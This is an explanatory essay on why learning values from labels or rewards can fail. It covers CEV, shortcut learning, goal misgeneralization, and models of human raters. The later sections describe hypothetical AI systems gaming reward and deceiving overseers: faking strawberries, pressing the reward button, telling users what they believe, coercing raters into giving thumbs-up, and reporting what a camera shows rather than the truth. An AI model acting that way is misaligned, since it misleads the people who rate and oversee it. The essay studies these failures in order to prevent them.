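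### Could a short phrase refer to all of it?

A short phrase, such as "what people would want on reflection", might pick out what people value even if nobody can list it. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay develops this idea with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is what he would choose if he knew better. Yudkowsky proposes that a machine should act on humanity's combined volition, or what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were, wherever those wishes agree.

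If this worked, it would remove much of the difficulty. Designers would not need Frankena's list or have to foresee life support, because the machine would work out what people would conclude about it. The machine would also allow for changes of mind. If people rejected the whole scheme on reflection, it would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down. The complexity thesis would still be true, since it exempts indirect rules, but it would matter much less.

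Yudkowsky describes a machine that takes a model of a person, Fred, "does . . . something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. The designers would have to define the complicated step. Fred's future wishes may depend on chance, which Yudkowsky calls spread. They may also contradict one another, which he calls muddle, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Fred may also want to kill Steve out of hatred while believing that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would set aside the wish to kill, but a program needs a rule for doing so, and a limit on how far it may change the model of Fred before the result stops being Fred's view.

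The method also has to combine people's wishes. Yudkowsky at first suggested that a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might give way to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Within days he decided that such rules might not belong in the machine's starting instructions. He hoped that a rough first version could derive a better one from humanity's volition, but he noted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that different first versions might lead to different answers.

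Observing people's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of both what someone wants and how that person plans, including any mistakes. If Fred reaches for an empty box, he may want a diamond and be wrong about where it is, or he may want an empty box and be right. They prove that behaviour doesn't determine which explanation is correct, however many situations an observer sees. Preferring simple explanations can't rule out wrong ones that would lead a machine to serve the person very badly. The observer also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from observation alone. They describe these assumptions as simple, so their result doesn't mean that designers would have to write out all of human morality.

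Arbital's extreme example of a short rule is a very small program that might rerun evolution until it produced a species similar to humanity, and then use that species to identify what is valuable. The program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. Arbital therefore limits its version of the thesis to practical and acceptable methods.

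An indirect rule, like a goal about diamonds, also has to be linked to the world. The machine would have to find people and their wishes in its own model of the world, and the Schiavo case left it in dispute what counts as a person. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky judges that his own proposal can't be achieved on a first attempt, because what the machine would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach without trial and error. He doesn't estimate how complicated it is.

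### Could values grow from simple rewards?

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. He imagined a utility function with 245 components and programmers who copy only ten of them into a machine, which then disregards the other 235. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, is a simpler account of where values come from. According to the theory, genes supply fairly crude reward circuitry, and learning builds values on top of it. Each value is a "shard" that becomes active in certain situations and influences decisions.

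CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by a research centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the person's reward centre activates, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends in similar situations.

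If this is right, the claim that human values are incompressible needs narrowing. A program containing the reward circuitry and the learning method might be fairly short, and it would generate values nobody had listed. The genome sets a rough upper limit on the size of the inborn part. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with values. Critics of the theory cite twin studies in which genes explain part of the variation in people's biases, and suspect that the inborn part is more than crude circuitry. But these studies don't show how long a description of the circuitry would be.

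Even with a short program for growing values, describing the values people now have would also require the experiences they learned from, which contain far more information than a page of code. People with similar circuitry grow up to disagree about feeding tubes and much else. Shard theory also doesn't reduce intrinsic complexity, since an adult with hundreds of learned influences, each tied to its own situations, has values at least as complicated as the ones Yudkowsky described.

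The theory would help most with method, because it suggests that designers could train a system with suitable rewards and experiences instead of specifying its goal, as Turner proposed for diamonds. Human childhood shows that such a process can produce people who care about one another without anyone defining friendship. But designers don't know the brain's circuitry in detail, and a machine that learns differently from a brain might acquire different values from the same rewards. In CHAI's example, the reward followed a smile and the person came to value a friend, but another learner could have come to value the smile itself.

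## Why can labelled examples teach a simple feature instead of the intended concept?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed training machines to recognise human happiness and using what they learned as the goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might value smiles instead of the people who smile, and fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Their dispute was about how a learner chooses among the many rules that fit its examples.

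### A machine that recognises smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for robots, such as Isaac Asimov's rule against injuring humans, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted machines whose "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". Designers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. Hibbard warned that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

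In a draft chapter from 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If it did, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the scenario contradicts itself because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn.

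Yudkowsky accepted that the machine could tell the two apart. In a mailing-list exchange from June of that year, which Hibbard (2006) quotes and disputes in *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky argued that telling two things apart does not determine which one counts. A program can establish that two photographs differ by comparing their pixels, without knowing what they show. But photographs have no inherent label marking them as positive examples of happiness. Whether a photograph is such an example depends on the concept someone has in mind. For example, a person sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, knowing that she is made of paint.

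Hibbard replied that people largely agree on how to classify things, which is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had also given up hard-wiring, and wanted the machine to keep learning to recognise people and their emotions.

This proposal is much better than the one from 2001. It solves the smiley-face problem as long as people judge each new kind of case before the machine acts on it. If they stop, the machine has to extend the old labels to new cases by itself. Yudkowsky also foresaw a machine that mass-produced objects that took few resources to make and, by its own standards, resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

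The 2001 proposal had another fault that better recognition would not fix. Smiles are only a proxy for happiness, so a machine that recognised human smiles perfectly could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That failure would come from the designers choosing the wrong concept, whereas the molecular smiley faces would come from failing to teach the machine the concept they chose.

### Two small datasets and a very large number

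Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay, illustrates that failure with two short lists. The training data contain three positive examples, all human smiles, and eight negative ones: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The machine later becomes far more capable and meets eleven new things, including nanofactories, which are machines that build objects molecule by molecule. At least two rules fit all the training labels but disagree about the new things:

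| New items | Rule 1: human smiles | Rule 2: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| One human smile | Positive | Positive |
| Two molecular smiley faces | Negative | Positive |
| Two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | Negative | Negative |

The designers want rule 1, but nothing in either list favours it. Rule 2 makes no mistakes on the training data, so even a more intelligent machine would find none.

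The essay then counts the possible rules for sorting black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels into positive and negative. Each picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. If each way of sorting all these pictures is a concept, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

Labels alone do not determine how to classify new examples. Suppose a picture has two pixels by two, each black or white. There are 16 such pictures and 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts that classify each picture as positive or negative. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so ten labelled pictures leave 64. Each of the six unlabelled pictures is positive under 32 of those concepts and negative under the other 32. A learner that treated all concepts as equally likely would therefore learn nothing about new pictures, however many it had already seen. Yudkowsky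 concludes that learning from labelled examples depends almost entirely on inductive bias, the learner's tendency to favour some concepts over others.

The essay's title is his name for the mistake of expecting a simple word, such as "happiness" or "good", to convey everything its user means by it. He thinks people make this mistake because they don't notice that they are using their values to settle borderline cases. They also never imagine most of these cases. For instance, nobody labelling photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece would have had to think about life support, so the labels could not teach a machine what to do about it.

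### The detector that learned the weather

*Magical Categories* retells a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly classified all of another 100 photographs that they had kept out of the training set. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

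The test on the other 100 photographs did not reveal this because those photographs were taken on the same cloudy and sunny days. In the exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky also imagined researchers who wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels, and got a network that detected tanks. They would have thought that network stupid. The labels fit both concepts equally well, so which one counts as the mistake depends only on what the researchers intended.

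Yudkowsky said the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, the events take place anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and the feature that distinguishes the photos is clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published a version that called it a "legend", but in a book of the same year Hubert told it again without that word. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to trace the story, considered a widely reused dataset as the source but ruled it out because the story was already in print by 1992.

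In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and the project's early studies describe processing that removed overall brightness from the pictures. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles at about that time on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no evidence that anyone showed he was right, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that people came to repeat his guess as fact.

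The same mistake has certainly happened elsewhere. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day, so the patterns could be used to identify the class. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In a competition to identify fish in photographs, contestants found that they could predict the species from the boat where the picture was taken.

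### An example with two features

We can work out exactly why a learner would use the weather rather than the tanks. Suppose each training example has two features. Feature A, which could stand for the photograph's brightness, is +3 for every positive example and −3 for every negative one. Feature B, the target, is +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

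Many pairs of weights classify every training example correctly. The maximum-margin rule is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers have proved the usual training method leads linear networks to this rule whenever a linear rule can separate the classes.

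The rule uses the smallest weights that give each positive example a total of at least 1 and each negative example a total of at most −1. If the weights are a and b, this means minimising a² + b² subject to 3a + b ≥ 1. The negative examples are mirror images of the positive ones, so they add no further condition. The answer is (0.3, 0.1), with a sum of squares of 0.1. Using only A would require weights of (0.33, 0), with a sum of about 0.11, while using only B would require (0, 1), with a sum of 1. The rule relies mainly on A because A's larger numbers allow smaller weights.

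Now suppose the two features conflict, with A at +3 and B at −1. A contributes +0.9 to the total and B contributes −0.1. The total is +0.8, so the rule predicts "positive" although the target is negative. The prediction will match the sign of A in every such conflict.

Adding one training example where A and B disagree changes the learned rule. If the example has A at −3, B at +1 and the label "positive", the weights must also satisfy −3a + b ≥ 1. Adding this to the earlier condition, 3a + b ≥ 1, gives 2b ≥ 2, so b must be at least 1. The smallest weights that work are now (0, 1), so the rule ignores A.

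The rule followed A because of how the features were scaled, not because A was a simpler idea. If B had been recorded as +10 or −10, the same training examples would have produced a rule that followed B. A feature can therefore be easy to learn simply because of how the input represents it.

One example was enough here because the rule had to classify every training example correctly. Many learners use regularisation, which accepts some error to keep the weights small. Suppose the learner minimises its average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose also that the label always matches B, and that A conflicts with B in 1 per cent of the training examples. The learned weights are then about (0.22, 0.33). In a conflict, A contributes about 0.65 and B only 0.33, so the rule still follows A. It switches to B only when conflicts make up slightly more than 2 per cent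 of the examples.

### What networks find easy

Most neural networks can draw curved and jagged boundaries as well as straight ones. Harshay Shah and colleagues (not the Shah who led *Goal Misgeneralization*) tested what such networks do when simple and complicated features compete. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough if every positive example has a higher value than every negative one, but the boundary needs four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands of values.

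In one experiment, the data had one simple feature and 249 complicated ones, and any one of the 250 was enough to predict the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled features' values among the examples so that the values no longer matched the labels. The network still separated the classes perfectly after they shuffled all 249 complicated features, but did no better than chance after they shuffled only the simple one. Networks trained on the same amount of data without the simple feature reached 100 per cent accuracy using the complicated ones, so those weren't too hard to learn.

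The researchers then stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time, while each complicated feature predicted it every time. The networks still used only the simple one, and they scored about 95 per cent on new data instead of a possible 100. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs (adversarial training) solved the problem.

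These datasets were artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier work used partly synthetic pictures because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. A stacked picture has a clear boundary between the digit and the truck, but a natural photograph has no such boundary between its features. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their results hold more widely.

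In natural photographs, networks often favour features that people would not consider simple. People classify solid objects mainly by shape, but image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mainly on texture. This usually works, but it could lead them to mistake a hairless cat's wrinkled skin for an elephant's. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, separates two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

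In one experiment, researchers generated data in which one feature, the core, matched the label 90 per cent of the time. A second feature, the shortcut, matched it no more often, but the researchers could make it easier for a network to detect by multiplying its signal. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied on the one that was easier to detect more than the best possible classifier would. With the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong, they did so even when the shortcut matched the label only 85 per cent of the time. Deeper networks were more biased towards the easily detected feature.

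In pictures, a feature can be more available because it is larger. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. Networks also got better at classifying photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds when researchers removed parts of the background or its colour.

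Linear models showed relatively little of this bias, probably because Hermann and colleagues' features were each wrong some of the time. The training data therefore contained many cases in which the two features disagreed, and such cases were also enough to correct the linear rule in the example with features A and B. Nonlinear networks kept their bias despite these cases. Hermann and colleagues also proved, using some approximations, that one simple type of network favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

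### Coins, cheese and keys

An agent can also learn a simple goal instead of the intended one. In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

The researchers interpreted the agent as having learned to run to the right, but it might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. To check, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The agent's training had also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them, so the two networks had learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

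Placing the coin at random in a few training levels made this failure much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In a related experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and gradually enlarged the region. These agents still relied on the corner until the region was quite large, even though it was now an imperfect guide to the cheese. This may be because the cheese was never far from the corner, so going there still brought the agent close to it. The number of examples a learner needs to tell the goal from the proxy therefore varies with the task.

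In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered, so it is not clear that the agent was wrong.

Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because the agent more often had a key to collect than a chest to open.

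Examples in a prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the language model Gopher was given ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown numbers, and the model had to ask the user for them before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rule "ask about every unknown" and the rule "always ask something before answering".

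### Why a good test score can hide the problem

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) explains why ordinary testing often misses shortcuts. Pictures of boats, for example, usually have a blue background. To measure how much a model relies on the background, Bombari and Mondelli replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and check whether the model's output still correlates with the original label.

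They prove that linear regression without regularisation does not, on average, rely on the background once there are enough data. But some regularisation usually makes a model more accurate on new data. Under certain assumptions about the data, they prove that the amount of regularisation that gives the lowest error on new data from the same source also makes the model rely on the background, and that slightly more would increase this reliance. The background is useful as long as most boats are on blue water, so a designer who tunes a model for the best score on held-out pictures rewards it for using the background. The researchers in the tank story would have had the same problem with their 100 spare photographs.

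Switching off regularisation doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli prove that one kind of very wide model behaves like a regularised linear model even without added regularisation. In their experiments, a small neural network also kept relying on the spurious feature with little or no regularisation, both on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks.

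Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study shortcuts that arise because most of the training examples share them. In a standard set of bird photographs, for example, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear in front of water. They prove that linear networks learn the majority's feature faster and also give it more weight once training is complete. In their simplest case, the weight on a group's feature is

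πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the size of the feature in that group, and v is the average variance within groups. With m and v both equal to 1, a group that makes up 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one that makes up 5 per cent gets 0.05. If the examples in each group are nearly identical, with v at 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The majority's advantage at the end of training therefore comes largely from variation within the groups, which real photographs have in abundance.

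This result limits two earlier explanations. Lim and colleagues show that the preference for the majority's feature can persist even when the training method controls the margin, so the maximum-margin rule behind the example with A and B can't be the only cause of shortcuts. They also show that linear models can learn shortcuts when the shortcut comes from an unbalanced dataset rather than just a strong signal. They found the same pattern in experiments with larger networks, including the type that Hermann and colleagues used on images, with shortcuts that predicted the label less well but were more available. Reward models trained on human ratings also have biases of this kind.

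### Does the number of possible concepts matter?

Critics of the argument in *Magical Categories* say that counting possible concepts proves very little, because the count is just as large for every task, including reading handwriting and recognising faces. If the number of possible concepts stopped networks from learning what people mean by "happy" from examples, it would also stop them from learning to recognise a handwritten seven. Yet networks trained on a minute fraction of the possible pictures classify new ones well, even though they are flexible enough to fit random labels.

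The critics are right that the count assumes nothing about how a learner chooses, and real learners don't choose concepts at random. They often succeed because they are biased towards simple rules. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), researchers often describe this bias as a benefit, a form of Occam's razor that lets networks generalise. Yudkowsky concluded that inductive bias determines which concept is learned, which is compatible with a bias that usually favours the intended one. But he was too pessimistic about how often it would. One of his examples of naive faith in simple categories was training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves. The strongest chess programs now use neural networks to judge positions.

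*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* makes a similar case about photographs. Engineers now routinely standardise the brightness of pictures and train on randomly altered copies, which makes the weather less useful as a clue. Large datasets come from many cameras and places, so a trick that works for one category rarely works for all. The essay cites a 2011 study in which a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs was tested on another. Its score fell from 57 to 36 per cent, a large drop that still left it far from useless. The essay also argues that such mistakes tend to correct themselves, because each error in use can become a new training example.

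This evidence is good for tasks like recognising cars. The training data show cars in so many settings that most proxies fail somewhere, and when a classifier makes a mistake, anyone can look at the picture and correct it. The evidence is weaker for the case that worried Yudkowsky. A machine that acts to get a high score can create situations that nobody has labelled because they have never existed, while a classifier only sorts the photographs it is given. Success on ordinary pictures doesn't show how a learned concept would apply to these new situations. Hibbard later proposed that people label such cases as they came up, but this would help only if people could see what the machine had done and judged it correctly.

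## Why can a model of the human rater fit the labels better than the intended concept does?

When people misjudge a case, their label trains the model to make the same mistake. A rule that predicts what the rater will say can therefore fit the training data better than the concept the rater had in mind. In the CoinRun levels, by contrast, every reward was correct, so "run to the right" could fit the rewards no better than "reach the coin".

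### From the strawberry to the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a machine with a deliberately modest task, getting a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. As Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* explains, the designers can ignore side effects, such as the machine mugging someone for a strawberry, and they already agree well enough on what a strawberry is. They only need the machine to distinguish a real strawberry from a plastic one.

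One person, User1, puts objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The label comes at the end of a causal chain. A farm grows the strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, believes it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The designers want the machine to learn about the fruit, but the label it receives is the button press.

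These links usually agree. But suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A rule about what causes button presses can account for this label, but a rule about strawberries or User2's beliefs can't. If a plastic strawberry fools User2, a rule about her beliefs predicts the press, but a rule about strawberries doesn't.

Later links in the causal chain from the strawberry to the button predict the label at least as well as earlier ones, because the earlier ones act through them. The strawberry affects the button only through User2's belief, so someone who knew her belief would learn nothing more about the button from the fruit. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. The links predict the label equally well only if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose instead that User2's belief is right 98 per cent of the time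 and her finger follows her belief 99.9 per cent of the time. Then the fruit predicts the button in about 97.9 per cent of cases, the belief in 99.9 per cent, and the force on the button in all of them.

Disambiguating examples have the opposite effect here. In CoinRun, levels with the coin in a random place corrected the agent because it was rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it was. But User2 labels the fruit according to what she believes, so each example where her belief is wrong is evidence for the wrong rule, unless someone discovers the mistake and changes the label.

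The machine can make the problem worse by running experiments. To test whether "strawberry" means "whatever User2 takes for a strawberry", it can build a convincing plastic one. User2 presses the button, which confirms the hypothesis. To test whether only the button matters, it can send a small robot to press the button while the pedestal is empty, and it again gets a positive label. The designers could add a User3 with an override switch, but the override would become another part of the labeling process that the machine could learn to predict or bypass. Arbital suggests that the machine should describe the possible meanings and ask which one people intended, because a real trial interferes with the labels that were supposed to provide the answer.

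Designers could also try to forbid the machine from using any rule that involves User2. Arbital warns that a machine allowed to consider only properties of the object on the pedestal could still learn a very complicated property that amounts to "would fool User2". Arbital does not consider this hopeless, and suggests, for example, fixing a limit on the complexity of the strawberry concept once the machine has learned it well enough.

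### How many bits is a mistake worth?

A rule that fits the labels better may still be a worse choice, because a complicated enough rule can fit any set of labels. One standard way to balance fit against simplicity is to imagine sending the labels to someone who can already see the objects. The message contains a rule and a list of corrections for the labels the rule gets wrong. The best rule makes the whole message shortest.

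Suppose User2 labels 1,000 objects and 20 of the labels, or 2 per cent, are mistakes. A message based on the true concept has to correct them. If it treats mistakes as random events with a 2 per cent chance each, the most efficient code spends log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.029 bits, on each correct label and log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.64 bits, on each mistake. The total is

980 × 0.029 + 20 × 5.64 ≈ 141 bits.

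Now suppose the mistakes follow a pattern, because User2 presses the button for anything small, red and dimpled. A rule that describes User2 predicts all 1,000 labels and needs no corrections. It gives the shorter message if describing her takes fewer than 141 bits more than describing strawberries. That is about 18 characters of ordinary text, too few to describe someone's eyesight and judgement in any detail. With only 1,000 labels, the true concept would probably give the shorter message.

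However, the allowance grows with the number of labels, while the description of User2 stays the same length. With 100,000 labels and the same rate of mistakes, she can cost up to 14,100 extra bits, which is most of a page of text. The allowance also depends on how often she is wrong:

| Labels that record a predictable mistake | Extra bits allowed with 1,000 labels | Extra bits allowed with 100,000 labels |
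|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 1,140 |
| 1% | 81 | 8,080 |
| 2% | 141 | 14,100 |
| 10% | 469 | 46,900 |

Careful labelling helps less than one might hope. Reducing the rate of mistakes from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a factor of 20, shrinks the allowance by a factor of only about 12. Collecting a hundred times as many labels more than cancels that reduction.

A model of the rater has an advantage over the intended concept only if the rater's mistakes are predictable. If User2's errors came from a random tremor in her hand, no description of her would help predict them, and both messages would need the same 141 bits of corrections. A larger dataset would then make it easier to identify the true concept.

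The learner can also gain from User2's mistakes without a complete model of her. If one exception, such as "also count glossy red toys", accounts for 10 of the 20 mistakes, correcting the other 10 takes 81 bits, compared with 141 bits for all 20. The exception is therefore worth including if it takes fewer than about 60 bits to state. A machine that learned this exception would accept a glossy red toy even though it had no concept of a rater.

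Describing User2 also takes fewer bits as a system learns more about people. A system that can already predict human behaviour doesn't have to build a model of her from nothing. It can refer to the model it already has, which might take very few bits. The problem could therefore appear late, according to Arbital. A machine that understood fruit but not psychology would learn about strawberries and pass its tests. A more capable successor, or the same machine after further learning, would then find that the psychological rule fits the labels better.

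This shows which rule best fits the labels, but a network may learn a different one. Training doesn't search for the shortest message, and the experiments on simplicity bias found that networks can ignore a feature that predicts the labels perfectly. A network might never find the rule about the rater, or might settle on the intended concept first.

### Honesty, or saying what the user believes

Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an introduction to AI alignment, sketches a chatbot with three parts. The actor proposes a reply. The model predicts how the user will respond, and to do this well it has to represent both whether the reply is true and what the user thinks. The critic uses these representations to predict the reward a person will give. The chatbot sends a reply only if the critic scores it highly, so the features the critic has learned to score highly act as the chatbot's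 goal.

At first the critic might check only whether the user is likely to say "great" or "amazing". With more training, it could learn to compare the reply with what the model represents as true and lower the score when they differ. This kind of honesty would predict reward well, because people give low ratings to statements they can tell are false.

The critic could also compare the reply with what the user believes. This rule disagrees with the honest one when the user is mistaken. If a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is the honest answer, but "Sydney" matches the user's belief. A user who never checks will reward "Sydney" and may mark "Canberra" as an error. Each of these ratings weakens the honest rule and strengthens the belief-matching one, and Skade concludes that honesty would lose out or never develop.

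Honesty is a harder case than the strawberry. A fruit is much simpler to describe than a person, so a model of the rater has to explain many mistakes in the labels to make up for its extra complexity. But both rules for the chatbot compare a reply with a set of beliefs, and the model has to represent both sets anyway. If the rules are about equally complex, a single predictable mistake in 1,000 labels, worth 11 bits, could be enough to favor the model of the rater. "Do what the user wants" does even worse in Skade's analysis, because working out what someone would like if they knew all the consequences is more complicated than predicting whether they will like a piece of text, and it also predicts the reward less well.

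Skade recommends treating this analysis with caution. Current language models have no separate critic trained from scratch. They first learn from human writing, and Skade thinks this is probably a good part of the reason they are mostly nice. Still, researchers have measured sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in models trained on human ratings.

In the published dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one writer argues that training would instil "don't hurt people" first, because that idea is easier to arrive at than a detailed model of how ratings come about, and that some of it should survive as training continues. The other replies that whenever high ratings and what they stand for diverge during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward.

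They test this on a hypothetical machine that might lock its raters into suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button. Designers could put the machine in a simulation and punish it whenever it did this to simulated raters. But the punishment would come from the real raters outside the simulation. A machine that pursued their ratings would therefore leave the simulated raters alone, and training would reinforce the reasoning that led it to do so. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to lock the real raters into the suits.

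The first writer concedes that the hopeful view needs the machine to generalise by the right amount. It has to get from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to "violating people's bodies is bad", without going on to "whatever the raters mark down is bad". The labels fit all of these rules, so they don't determine where the machine stops. The outcome then depends largely on how strongly training changes a system that already gets nearly full reward, which is an empirical question.

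### A diamond in a vault

The same problem arises for a diamond, even though its definition fits in a sentence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. The system has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the video would look fine. The system's internal state might still contain the information that the diamond is gone, since the system needs to represent what the thief does to predict the video. The report is named after the problem of getting this information out.

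The designers train an additional network, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They supply the answers in cases they think they can judge. The reporter could learn to do what they intend and become what Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a direct translator, which finds the facts in the system's state and puts them into human terms. But it could also become a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. If a thief has put a picture over the camera lens and taken the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

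If the training answers include even a few cases in which a trick fooled the designers, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does. The designers could keep only the cases they feel sure about, and if all of those answers are right, the two reporters fit them equally well. Inductive bias then determines which one the system learns, as it did with smiles and smiley faces. Christiano, Cotra and Xu doubted that a preference for simple rules would favour the direct translator. Translation has to connect the system's concepts to human ones, so it could become more complicated as the system's model of the world grows more sophisticated, while the simulated human stays the same.

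"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" goes through a series of training methods and describes how each might still produce a human simulator. It considers worst cases and rejects any method that could plausibly fail, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would go wrong.

The goal is physical, so someone can still open the vault and test the stone. As long as nobody can fool the inspectors, their results would expose a reporter that only reported what the camera appeared to show.

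### Why can't designers subtract the mistakes?

Designers would need to know which labels are mistakes before they could fix the problem by modeling the raters, errors included, and then removing the errors. But User2's press for a plastic strawberry, like Fred's reach for the empty box, could be a mistake or what she wanted.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour can't settle such questions, R is a reward function for what a person wants and p is a planner that turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then a pair of p and R explains the behaviour whenever

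p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner makes this equation true.

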